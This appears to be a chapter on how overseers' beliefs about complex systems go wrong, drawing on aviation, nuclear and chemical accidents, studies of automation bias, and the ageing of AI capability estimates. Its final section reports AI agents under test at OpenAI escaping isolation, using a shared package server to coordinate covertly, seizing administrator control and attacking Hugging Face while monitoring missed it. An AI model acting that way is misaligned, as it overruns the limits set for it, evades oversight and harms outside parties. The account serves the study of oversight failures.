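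Other people did know, because a relief valve had stuck open in September 1977 at Davis-Besse, another plant with a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The operators there had also cut back the emergency water, apparently because the pressurizer level was rising. The reactor was running at 9 percent power and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes, so the event did little harm. Babcock & Wilcox and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission both investigated. An engineer at the company wrote in an internal memo that the same event at full power might well have uncovered the core. Neither organisation told other plants what their operators should do.

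The hot pipe shows how a reading can lose its value as a warning. One emergency procedure gave 200°F as the sign of an open valve. But a valve on that line had been leaking slightly for some time, and the shift supervisor remembered normal readings of about 198°F and sometimes just over 200°F. He recalled seeing about 230°F during the accident, which he thought was leftover heat. The recorded temperature reached 285°F.

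Alarms had lost their value in a similar way. According to the Kemeny Commission's findings on the plant's owner, a shift supervisor testified that the control room had never had fewer than 52 alarms lit. More than 100 went off early in the accident, and the operators had no way to suppress the unimportant ones. The printer that listed them fell more than an hour behind. So the information that contradicted the valve light reached the control room, but it was mixed with a lot of irrelevant information.

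### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris fell into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. The BEA, the French agency that investigates air accidents, published its final report in 2012, after searchers recovered the flight recorders from the seabed. The recorders preserved what the pilots said and did, but the BEA had to infer what they believed, and its report presents those conclusions as inferences.

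The captain was resting and two copilots were at the controls when ice crystals probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The autopilot disconnected, and the speed on the left-hand display dropped from about 275 knots to 60. Eleven seconds later the pilot who was not flying announced, correctly, that they had lost the speeds, but neither copilot called for the unreliable airspeed procedure. The aircraft's computers had detected that the speeds disagreed, but the cockpit messages listed consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and not the disagreement itself. These messages had not appeared when the copilots practised this fault in a simulator a few months earlier.

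Meanwhile the pilot flying had raised the nose. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet towards 38,000 and lost speed. Forty-six seconds after the autopilot disconnected, a continuous stall warning began. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but the pilot kept raising it. For about half a minute while the warning sounded, all three speed displays were correct again. Neither pilot ever mentioned the warning.

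The BEA offers explanations at more than one of Endsley's levels. The pilots may not have noticed the warning, because another alert had been sounding for 34 of the previous 46 seconds. They may have heard it but distrusted it, because it had sounded twice, briefly, at the start. Or the pilot flying may have thought the aircraft was going too fast. He reduced the thrust shortly before the warning, and later said he had the impression of speed and tried to extend the speedbrakes. The aircraft was shaking, which it does only near a stall, but the theoretical training had also associated shaking with excessive speed.

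A false belief about how the aircraft behaved may have strengthened the false belief about its state. In normal operation the A330's computers prevent a stall, and many pilots believed that the aircraft could not stall. The loss of reliable airspeed had switched this protection off. The other copilot read out the change, but the pilot flying may not have grasped what it meant. He also applied full thrust with the nose high, a strategy similar to one that works at low altitude. France and Thomas used this accident to demonstrate their extension, applying it to pitch control during stall recovery.

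No single false belief explains everything he did. Reducing thrust and raising the nose would suit an aircraft that was too fast, while full thrust would suit one close to a stall. The BEA concludes that he mixed responses to the two situations. An investigator who attributed a single wrong model to him would probably overstate how clear his picture was.

The stall warning then became misleading. It depends on the angle at which the wing meets the air, and the aircraft's computers reject measurements of that angle when the measured speed is below 60 knots. After 54 seconds the aircraft was so slow that the warning stopped, although the stall had worsened. When the pilot later lowered the nose, the measurements became valid again and the warning returned. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose was a mistake. We can't tell from the recordings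 whether this pilot did so, but the warning was badly designed either way because it stopped as the danger grew.

The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, just as the stall warning stopped. The altitude was close to what it had been when he left. To understand the situation, he needed to know what had happened while he was away, but the copilots could only tell him that they had lost control and tried everything. He did not identify the stall either, and the aircraft hit the water less than three minutes after he returned.

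Designers and regulators had also relied on the false assumption that a crew who lost their airspeed readings would keep control, diagnose the fault quickly and find the right procedure. The BEA points out that a pilot is unlikely to experience even an approach to a stall more than a few times in a career. Neither copilot had trained in flying by hand at high altitude.

### Mode confusion

The flight director also confused the pilots of Air France 447. It is a pair of crossbars on the display that show the pilot how to pitch and bank the aircraft. The bars disappeared and came back several times. Four seconds before the continuous stall warning, they returned in a mode that directed a climb of 1,400 feet a minute, and the pilots never called out the change. The pilot flying may have followed the bars, believing they were keeping him at cruising altitude.

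A mode is a setting that changes what a system does with the same input. Mode confusion occurs when a person expects the behaviour of one mode while the system is in another. On a simple machine the user selects every mode, so the usual mistake is forgetting which one is on. Nadine Sarter and David Woods, who studied airline pilots in the 1990s, showed why keeping track of the mode is harder with more capable automation. Their paper *How in the World Did We Ever Get into That Mode?* (1995) explains that cockpit automation can change modes by itself, for example when the aircraft reaches a target altitude, or as a side effect of an instruction about something else. Pilots then cannot know the mode just by remembering their own actions.

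They had tested pilots' understanding the year before, in *Pilot Interaction with Cockpit Automation II*. Twenty airline pilots flew a simulated flight with events chosen to expose gaps in their knowledge of the flight management system, the computer that guides the aircraft along its route. The pilots could make the system work in standard situations but had difficulty in unusual ones that left little time to think. Neither the pilots nor their employers could therefore have learned much from routine success about the quality of the pilots' mental models.

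Pilots can miss a mode change even when the cockpit displays it. In *Pilots' Monitoring Strategies and Performance on Automated Flight Decks*, Sarter, Randall Mumaw and Christopher Wickens (2007) tracked the eyes of airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots watched basic flight information such as speed and altitude much more than the mode display, and often failed to notice when the automation changed modes. This is a failure at Endsley's first level, but it is understandable because a mode display gives useful information only when it contradicts what the pilot expects.

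Software agents have modes too. A coding agent might only draft a plan in one mode, ask before each command in another, and run commands without asking in a third. An engineer who mistakenly thinks the agent will ask first may leave it unattended with access to a live system because doing so seems safe.

### Watching instead of acting

Automation can also weaken a person's picture just by giving them less to do. Endsley and Esin Kiris tested this in *The Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problem and Level of Control in Automation* (1995). Their participants made navigation decisions with the help of an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. Participants' control ranged from deciding alone, to approving or vetoing the program's choice, to leaving every decision to it. Then the program failed and the participants had to decide for themselves.

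People who had left the decisions to the program took longer to recover and had lower situation awareness. They had seen the relevant facts about as well as the others but understood them less well, so Endsley and Kiris attributed the difference to the change from active to passive processing. Keeping people partly involved in the decisions reduced the loss of awareness. The experiment used driving directions, a very different task from running a reactor, so it is better evidence for the mechanism than for the size of the effect in a control room.

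Linda Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) analysed 18 experiments in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*. When the automation worked, performance improved and workload tended to fall as it took over more of the work. When it failed, people who had relied on more automation performed worse and had lower situation awareness. This harm was most likely to appear when automation went from analysing information to choosing what to do. An AI agent that plans and carries out its own steps is well beyond that point.

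Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning dispute how far this result extends. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), they report that the expected trade-off did not appear in tests with licensed operators in a realistic nuclear plant simulator. Wickens, Onnasch and their co-authors replied that the tests had not properly examined what happens when automation fails, which is when the drawback of more automation should appear. Both sides have a point, because the laboratory studies mostly used simpler tasks and less experienced people, but a study can't measure that drawback unless it includes the right kind of failure. The safest reading is that the trade-off is real in the laboratory and that its size in skilled work remains uncertain.

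### Accepting what the machine suggests

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without enough independent checking. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) separated two forms of it using a simulated flight task. People with a highly but not perfectly reliable computer aid missed events that the aid failed to point out. They also followed its wrong advice when other instruments they knew to be fully reliable contradicted it. People without the aid did better at the monitoring task. An overseer makes the first kind of error by assuming an agent is idle because its logs show little activity, and the second by approving a command because the agent recommended it.

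Language models produce the same effect in professionals. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi, Ayesha Ali and colleagues (2025) ran a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in using AI. The doctors diagnosed six written cases and could consult advice from a language model. The advice was correct for half the doctors, while the other half saw advice with errors planted in three of the cases. The first group scored 84.9 percent and the second 73.3 percent, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment.

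The comparison group had good advice rather than none, so part of the difference comes from help that the second group never received. The trial doesn't show how many of those doctors would have reached the right diagnosis alone, but 20 hours of training was not enough to make them reject all the planted errors.

Doctors can also trust AI too little. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Ethan Goh, Robert Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4. Those doctors had a median score of 76 percent, against 74 percent for doctors with only conventional resources, which is no clear difference. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who had GPT-4 gained little from a tool that could have helped them a lot, so warning them to trust AI less would have been bad advice.

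Some remedies work, at least in experiments. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested designs that make people think before they accept a machine's suggestion, for example by requiring them to make their own decision before they see it. Among 199 participants, these designs reduced overreliance more than simple explanations did, but participants gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that helped most. A company that chooses review software by its reviewers' preferences could therefore pick a version that does less to prevent overreliance.

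### Measuring what people believe about AI systems

Accident investigators have to infer what an operator believed, but researchers studying language models can ask people how likely an answer is to be correct and then check it. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed participants a model's answers to multiple-choice and short-answer questions, along with its explanations, and asked them to estimate the chance that each answer was right. They compared these estimates with the model's internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities it assigned to possible answers.

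People overestimated how often the models were right, and they were worse than the models' own confidence at separating correct answers from wrong ones. Longer explanations raised people's confidence even when the answers were no more accurate. Training that rewards convincing output could exploit this weakness. The researchers then rewrote the explanations to match the models' internal confidence, using phrases such as "I am not sure" where it was low. This reduced the overestimation and brought people closer to the models' own ability to separate correct answers from wrong ones. It required no training, only adding information about confidence that the models' default wording had left out. The remedy depends on the internal confidence being reasonably accurate, so it would not help with a model that was confidently wrong.

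An overseer also has to guess how well a system will do on tasks they have not seen it try. For *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (2024), Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan collected about 19,000 such guesses. People saw how a model had answered one question and predicted whether it would get another right. They generalised much as they would about a person, who can usually do easy sums after solving hard ones, but language models' abilities are less regular. When mistakes had serious consequences, a more capable model could do worse on the tasks people chose to give it, because its successes had encouraged them to trust it with tasks it would get wrong.

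Direct experience doesn't always correct these beliefs. Joel Becker, Nate Rush and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied sixteen experienced programmers in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025). The programmers completed 246 tasks on projects they knew well, with AI tools randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. Beforehand, they expected the tools to cut their working time by 24 percent. Afterwards, they thought the tools had cut it by 20 percent, but the tasks had taken 19 percent longer with AI. The slowdown may not apply to current tools, since the study used those of early 2025. The misjudgement is harder to dismiss, because skilled programmers were wrong even about the direction of the tools' effect on their own work, just after using them.

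Evidence on how people supervise agents in daily work is thinner. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (Anthropic, 2026) reports usage data for the coding agent from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. New users let the agent run without approving each action in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users did so in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users, so the drop in step-by-step approval does not by itself show growing complacency. They may have switched from checking every step to watching for signs of trouble, which could be a sensible use of limited attention.

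Usage data can't show how well people review agents' work. An interruption shows that a user noticed something, but errors that nobody noticed aren't counted. A low refusal rate doesn't show that reviewers are careless, because most of what they approve may be fine. To measure how well they review, researchers would have to plant known errors in the agents' work, as the trial with the doctors in Pakistan did with diagnoses, and count how many the reviewers catch.

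## Models that were right until the system changed

A controller can learn a system thoroughly, check its beliefs against good evidence, and still be wrong later because somebody changes the system. This can happen even if nothing breaks and every instrument reads correctly. Leveson calls this asynchronous evolution, a term she takes from the French psychologist Jacques Leplat. It means that one part of a system changes without matching changes in the parts that depend on it. The unchanged part may be a machine, a procedure or somebody's belief.

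A change in the system can make the assumptions in a program or a safety analysis wrong. Engineers kept the Ariane 4's inertial reference software for the Ariane 5, although the new rocket flew a different trajectory. In a safety analysis of heart pacemakers, engineers assumed that patients would be adults who lay quietly in the doctor's office while the doctor programmed the device, but doctors later began fitting pacemakers in children.

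People who change a system often don't know who relies on the old arrangement, and may never tell them about the change. Leveson therefore wants engineers to record the assumptions behind a safety analysis where their successors can find them. Kelly and McDermid describe the same difficulty with safety cases, the written arguments that a system is safe, in *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Maintenance*. A new design can undermine part of the argument, but many engineers had no systematic way to work out which part.

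### The catalyst at Moerdijk

Shell believed that ethylbenzene, the liquid used for warming at Moerdijk, could not react with the catalyst. This belief rested on a 1977 test at 130°C with the catalyst then in use, according to *Explosions at Shell Moerdijk*, a summary from the Dutch engineers' institute KIVI. Leveson's *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident* traces what happened next, using the Dutch Safety Board's investigation.

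| Year | What happened | How Shell responded |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Soon after the plant first opened, operators fed in hydrogen too fast and set off a runaway reaction | Added temperature safety devices, but still held that a runaway could not happen |
| 1999–2000 | A new catalyst became available for testing | Tested it mainly for normal production, not for startup |
| 2010 | A runaway at a sister plant in Nanhai, China, went hundreds of degrees above the Moerdijk reactors' design temperature | Blamed a hydrogen leak, although the operators suspected ethylbenzene |
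| 2011 | The manufacturer changed its process, which left much more hexavalent chromium in the catalyst | Missed the change, which the manufacturer's safety sheet did not point out |
| 2014 | The plant was due to receive the new catalyst | Assumed that it had the same properties as the old one and did no laboratory tests |

Shell had also generalized a result for one catalyst at one temperature into a belief that ethylbenzene was safe. Marion den Hollander, a safety engineer at Shell, later explained in a talk reported in KIVI's *Boom what happened* that the company had left this reaction out of its runaway tests because it considered the liquid inert. The tests therefore could not have shown that the belief was wrong.

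Moerdijk only partly fits the pattern of a correct belief made false by an unseen change. Two earlier runaways had given Shell reason to doubt its belief. It's also hard to say when the belief became false. The Nanhai runaway came before the manufacturer's 2011 change, and Leveson writes that the switch to a new catalyst had already raised the risk.

The belief that ethylbenzene was inert also made other precautions look unnecessary. The plant's designers had specified heating at 30°C an hour, but the operators' instructions omitted this, and the operators and the process engineer agreed on 50°C an hour. The instructions also omitted the rule to circulate ethylbenzene for at least six hours before introducing hydrogen. The operators started heating after about 45 minutes, which would have been acceptable with an inert liquid. They had based their instructions largely on the 2011 version,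 which drew on the one from 2007. Shell had a procedure for assessing changes, but nobody applied it to these changes.

On 3 June 2014 the operators started heating at about 9 p.m. The flow of ethylbenzene to the second reactor became unstable and left some of the catalyst dry. In those zones the remaining liquid reacted with barium chromate in the catalyst, and there was too little liquid to carry the heat away. As the zones grew hotter, ethylbenzene also reacted with copper oxide and produced gas. At 10:16 p.m. a safety device closed the gas outlet to keep liquid out of the flare, and nobody reopened it. At about 10:47 the pressure began to climb from 7 bar, and it reached at least 93 bar. The temperature alarms sounded 23 seconds before the explosion, too late for anyone to reconsider their assumptions about the chemistry.

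At Nanhai, the operators circulated the liquid for six hours before heating it and opened the gas outlet in time. Those precautions and a lucky pump failure prevented an explosion, even though Shell held the same false belief.

The Institution of Chemical Engineers' *Moerdijk incident summary* recommends a rigorous review before any change to a plant or its procedures. Shell reviewed the new catalyst in 2014, but the review repeated the assumption it should have tested. A laboratory test under startup conditions would have been much more useful. Leveson suggests a standing check for changes in the catalyst, which could have prompted such a test.

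### Updates that change where an AI system fails

Software providers change their products far more often than chemical companies change their catalysts. Even an improvement can mislead users who have learned where the old version fails. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) describes a doctor who uses an AI system to predict which patients will return to hospital. The system is right 95 percent of the time, and she has learned that she can trust it with elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is right 98 percent of the time but makes its errors on elderly patients, and she has no reason to start checking those predictions.

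Bansal and colleagues tested the idea with an online game. Participants judged whether each of 150 objects was defective, with advice from an AI that was right 80 percent of the time. The AI's errors followed a pattern that participants could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Participants earned 4 cents for accepting correct advice and lost 16 cents for accepting wrong advice. They could also get a guaranteed correct answer without the AI, but this earned nothing. Halfway through, the researchers raised the AI's accuracy to 85 percent.

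Participants did better with the improved version than with the old one if it made no new kinds of error, but they did worse if it made errors where the old version had been reliable.

The payments help explain why. A participant who knows exactly when to trust the original AI accepts its advice on 80 of every 100 objects and earns $3.20. Suppose that the update introduces x errors among those 80, and the participant doesn't notice. Each one turns a gain of 4 cents into a loss of 16, so the earnings per 100 objects are

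$3.20 − $0.20x

With five new errors, the participant's earnings fall to $2.20. The update also corrects ten old errors, but the participant gains nothing from that while still avoiding the AI's advice on those objects. Someone who learned the new pattern perfectly would earn $3.40, only 20 cents more than before. One unnoticed new error per 100 objects therefore costs the participant 20 cents, as much as the improvement could add.

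The researchers chose a large penalty to imitate high-stakes decisions, and the update might have done less harm with a smaller one. Participants could also relearn the pattern, and their performance settled after the disruption. The game is good evidence that an accurate update can make a person and an AI perform worse together, but it doesn't show how often this happens at work.

Bansal and colleagues also measured how many new errors ordinary retraining creates. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old version got right that the new version still gets right. They trained programs to predict reoffending, loan defaults and deaths in hospital, first on 200 examples, then on 5,000. The larger training sets improved every program, but compatibility scores ranged from 40 to 76 percent. Most commercial updates probably involve a smaller change than a 25-fold increase in data. Penalising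 new errors during training raised compatibility with little loss of accuracy at first, but further gains reduced accuracy more. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) extended the method by adapting the penalty to each user, since users differ in which cases they have learned to trust the program on.

Language models are hard to learn, and users often don't find out whether an answer was right. A model can also change without getting a new name. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, a May 2026 post by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares two checkpoints (versions saved during development) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The newer checkpoint was the first model to complete a simulated cyberattack called "Cooling Tower", succeeding in three of ten attempts. AISI's earlier report was accurate about the version it tested, but anyone still relying on it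 had an outdated view of the model.

When a company announces a model update, an overseer at least has a reason to weigh new observations more heavily than old ones, which a silent update doesn't provide. The company also has to check whether safeguards built for the old model still work on the new one.

### How fast an estimate of ability ages

Assessments of what AI can do also go out of date, mostly because people treat them as describing the best AI available, and then a better model comes out. A model whose weights stay fixed doesn't improve by itself, though better tools or a larger computing budget may let it do more.

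Researchers often measure this progress with a time horizon, which METR introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take human experts. A model with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in minutes, because the horizon describes the task's difficulty, not the model's running time.

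If the horizon doubles every T months, an assessment that is a months old understates it by a factor of

2^(a/T)

With a doubling time of 4 months, an assessment from 6 months ago is too low by a factor of 2^1.5, or about 2.8. The table gives the factor for other ages and doubling times.

| Doubling time | 3 months old | 6 months old | 12 months old |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 1.3 | 1.7 | 2.8 |
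| 4.7 months | 1.6 | 2.4 | 5.9 |
| 4 months | 1.7 | 2.8 | 8.0 |

Whether an error of this size matters depends on the decision. Suppose a company always uses the latest model, the model's horizon doubles every 4 months, and the company has decided to add restrictions once the horizon reaches 8 hours. If the last test gave 1 hour, the company has a year before it needs the restrictions. If the test gave 4 hours, it has 4 months. Managers relying on a six-month-old report would underestimate the horizon by the same factor in both cases, but only in the second would they leave out restrictions they had already decided they needed.

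AISI's estimates of AI's cyber ability show that the estimated rate of progress can go out of date too. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete was doubling every 8 months. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* gave the public roughly the same figure. By February 2026, AISI had cut its internal estimate to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted. In May, AISI said it was unclear whether the two models were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

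Suppose an overseer had sensibly corrected an old assessment using the 8-month doubling time. If the real doubling time was 4.7 months, the corrected number would still have been about 30 percent too low after six months, and less than half the true value after a year. The controller of the leaking tank makes the same error if it still allows for a leak of 1 cm a minute after the leak has become faster.

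### When the test runs out

An out-of-date estimate is easy to replace as long as the test can still measure newer models. The longest task in AISI's cyber suite takes a human expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take 8 hours or more. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and also on the sixth once AISI removed its limit on how much text the model could process. AISI keeps that limit partly because without it the success rates are too high to calculate a horizon.

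METR has the same problem. In January 2026 it raised the number of tasks in its suite lasting at least 8 hours from 14 to 31, according to its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026). A little over three months later, the larger suite was no longer enough. On 8 May, METR added an early version of Mythos Preview to its running list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The notice was still there in early September.

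METR calculates a horizon by fitting a curve that shows how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. To locate the point where the chance is 50 percent, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model solves nearly all the tasks, the point lies beyond the longest ones, and its position depends mostly on the curve shape METR assumed.

A depth gauge that stops at 1 metre gives the same reading whether the water is 1 metre deep or 3. Similarly, an overseer who sees two successive models score close to the maximum on a test might conclude that progress has stopped, when in fact the test can no longer detect it.

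Some models are also missing from the list. METR says an evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks and warns readers not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. It names GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.3 as models without a published horizon. An overseer who takes the highest number on the page as the current limit of AI could be wrong even on the day METR updates it.

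### Steady trends and old results that still hold

An old assessment can still be useful if growth since then has been regular. METR's 2025 paper found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and that exponential growth fitted the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbolic curve, whose growth rate keeps rising. AISI calculates that METR's later results imply a consistent doubling time of 4.2 months since late 2024. AISI's own estimate is 4.7 months, and it stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one model was left out. When growth is this regular, someone who knows the date of an assessment can correct it with the formula above.

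Choosing the rate is harder. The horizon grows about 3.3-fold in a year if it doubles every seven months, and 7.2-fold if it doubles every 4.2 months. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, found that cyber ability was growing more slowly than AISI had estimated in February. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports Lyptus's doubling times as 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. The two groups used different success rates and computing budgets, so both results could be right.

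Old measurements can also be too high. METR attributes the revisions in its January update mainly to new tasks and random variation between runs, and less to its new testing software. *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (METR, 2026) considers errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. One method suggests that correcting these errors would lower the best models' 50 percent horizons by about 30 percent, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to a 60 percent reduction.

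For a recent assessment, measurement error can matter as much as age. Suppose the horizon doubles every 4 months. If the true horizon was 30 percent lower than METR's figure, the best available model would match that figure about two months after the measurement. If it was 60 percent lower, this would take a little over five months. After a year, the horizon would have increased eightfold, and even the larger error would be small by comparison.

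Old conclusions about what AI cannot do may stay true longer in fields where it started far behind. METR's *Time horizon limitations* (2026) puts time horizons for visual computer use, where a model works from what is on the screen, at 40 to 100 times below those for software tasks, and attributes the gap partly to poor perception. At one doubling every 4 months, closing a gap of that size would take 21 to 27 months, even if software ability stood still. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, so a low starting point doesn't imply slow progress. Because of the gap, though, an overseer can't use a software time horizon to judge how well an agent will operate a screen.

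## Several controllers who believe different things

A controller can have an accurate, up-to-date model and still fail to prevent an accident because another controller of the same system has a different one. Most dangerous systems have several controllers, such as the pilots and computers of an airliner, or the engineers, security staff and managers who oversee an AI agent. Their models can differ in detail but must match on any fact that more than one controller acts on.

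Controllers also need some idea of what the others believe. A driver who has the right of way at a crossroads can still collide with one who wrongly believes they have it. The first driver needs to notice that the other car isn't slowing down, as well as know the rules of the road.

Leveson lists coordination between controllers as a source of accidents separate from the faults of any single controller. The risk is greatest where responsibilities overlap or meet. If two controllers can both operate the same equipment, they may give it conflicting commands, or each may leave a job to the other. If one controller's responsibility ends where another's begins, both models may omit a fact about the boundary. A system can still be unsafe when its controllers agree, as at Moerdijk, where everyone wrongly believed that a runaway reaction was impossible.

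### Pilots and their automation

On 19 September 2008 a Learjet 60 was taking off from Columbia, South Carolina, when a tyre exploded. The pilots tried to stop on the runway and commanded reverse thrust. According to Thomas (2020), in *System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, the explosion had damaged the landing gear sensors, and the computer's model now showed the aircraft as in flight. The computer ignored the pilots' command and increased thrust instead. The crash destroyed the aircraft.

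The pilots commanded reverse thrust to stop on the runway, which shows that they believed, correctly, that the aircraft was on the ground. The computer was wrong, but its refusal would have protected an aircraft that really was in the air, where reverse thrust can cause a crash. The software on the airliner that slid along a wet runway blocked reverse thrust for the same reason. Besides refusing the command, the Learjet's computer did the opposite of what the pilots wanted. Thomas points out that the Learjet's control system operated exactly as its designers had intended.

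The pilots therefore needed an accurate picture of both the aircraft and the state the computer had stored. Knowing the stored state might have led them to give up on reverse thrust and try to cut the engines' power some other way. We can't tell from their command whether they worked this out, and they had very little time.

The computer received evidence that it didn't use. Pilots hardly ever request reverse thrust in the air, so the request suggested that the aircraft was on the ground. A designer can't make the computer carry out every request, because the block exists for the rare occasion when a pilot selects reverse thrust by mistake. But when a command contradicts the computer's model, the computer could at least alert the pilots to the conflict.

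The crew of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 had different information from each other and from their automation. Their Boeing 777 was approaching San Francisco in 2013 when the pilot flying disconnected the autopilot and moved the thrust levers to idle. The autothrottle, which can adjust engine power by itself, switched to a mode called HOLD and left the levers where they were. With the autopilot off, switching off both pilots' flight directors would have taken the autothrottle out of HOLD. The pilot flying called for this, as standard procedure required, and his colleague replied "okay", but the colleague's own flight director stayed on. When the pilot flying raised the nose to slow the descent, the engines remained at idle, and the aircraft hit a sea wall.

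Thomas, who warns that his account is simplified, suggests that the pilot flying thought both flight directors were off and expected the autothrottle to add power. Nothing in the cockpit showed him the position of his colleague's switch. His colleague's "okay" acknowledged the request, but the pilot flying could easily have taken it to mean that the job was done. The valve light at Three Mile Island had the same weakness, because it showed what the valve had been commanded to do, not whether it had done it.

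### A check that each group left to another

On 30 April 1999 a Titan IV rocket left a Milstar satellite, built for US military communications, in a useless orbit. The rocket's upper stage had lost control because somebody had entered a constant in its flight software with the decimal point one place too far to the left, making it ten times too small. Several groups worked on checking the software, but nobody tested the actual load tape, which carried the numbers for that flight, because each group thought another had done so. Leveson's book covers the loss in an appendix.

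The groups held false beliefs about one another. Suppose each of three groups would catch a wrong constant 90 percent of the time if it tested the tape. If all three test it, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that they all miss the error is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If each leaves the tape to the others, they are certain to miss it. A manager who sees three groups checking the software can't tell these situations apart. The manager has to ask who tested the tape that is going to fly, because every group could honestly say that it had tested the software.

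### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures how well a model can exploit security flaws in software. Each agent was supposed to have no access to the internet or to other agents. But the agents shared an internal server that supplied them with software packages, and they used it as a message board.

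Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying what the agents did. They report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and about 700 of them joined the attack.

Some people at OpenAI had known about an earlier message board for weeks. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), an internal team saw an agent using one around 26 May, and saw agents reach the internet when they shouldn't have. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced it to an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using the package server to exchange messages. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI doesn't explain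 this advice, so it isn't clear whether they misjudged the danger or followed a rule that didn't require them to stop the run.

The agents' activity knocked the server out on 4 July, and responders discovered the next day that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, replaced it, fixed the flaws it had found and restarted the tests on 7 July. The leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents still did not know that the message board existed or why it mattered. By 6 July, 41 days had passed since the internal team saw the board, and nine since the responders did.

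OpenAI's repairs suited a server with security holes, but did much less about agents that had learned to use shared equipment to find one another. Some of the agents that ran after the restart came from a model OpenAI had trained while the earlier board was in use. They reached the internet again just after midnight on 8 July, and by that afternoon they were exchanging messages on the new server.

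Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published three days later, correctly attributed the intrusion to an autonomous system of AI agents. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents were responsible when it contacted Hugging Face as a customer on 17 July to ask whether the intrusion had affected OpenAI's data.

OpenAI found out partly by luck. On 19 July it received an alert about agents attacking its own systems, a separate incident from the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating, staff found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company on 20 July. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigators had found the name of OpenAI's package server. Each company had evidence the other needed, and the connection became clear when they compared it.

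Bruce Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions over roughly 108 hours, an average of about 160 an hour.

The table lists the main gaps. Where the record contains only a decision, the table gives the belief that would explain it.

| Who | What they believed | What was so | How long the gap lasted | Who discovered it | Source |
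|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's incident leaders | Agents had compromised a server | Agents were also using it to communicate | At least 41 days after the first sighting | An internal team around 26 May, and responders on 27 June | OpenAI alone |
| OpenAI staff who restarted the tests | The repaired environment was isolated | Agents had internet access from 8 July | 11 days, until the alert | OpenAI, after the alert on 19 July | OpenAI alone for what staff knew |
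| OpenAI, as a customer | The intrusion might have exposed its data | Its own agents were the intruders | 3 days from its first contact | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing evidence | OpenAI alone |
| Hugging Face | An AI agent system was responsible | This was true, and the system was OpenAI's | 4 days from its disclosure | OpenAI and Hugging Face, by comparing evidence | Hugging Face and OpenAI |
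| The agents | A scorer would read their transcripts and reject cheating | OpenAI ran no such check | From 8 or 9 July to at least 13 July | People, since the agents did not find out in that time | Wijk and colleagues |

Most of what is known about OpenAI's staff comes from OpenAI. The company set the dates for the outside investigation and could remove non-public information from the investigators' report. The terms excluded OpenAI's safeguards and its internal investigation. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. A commenter on their report on LessWrong, a discussion forum, still called the terms extremely restrictive and asked for the kind of access given to the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air accidents.

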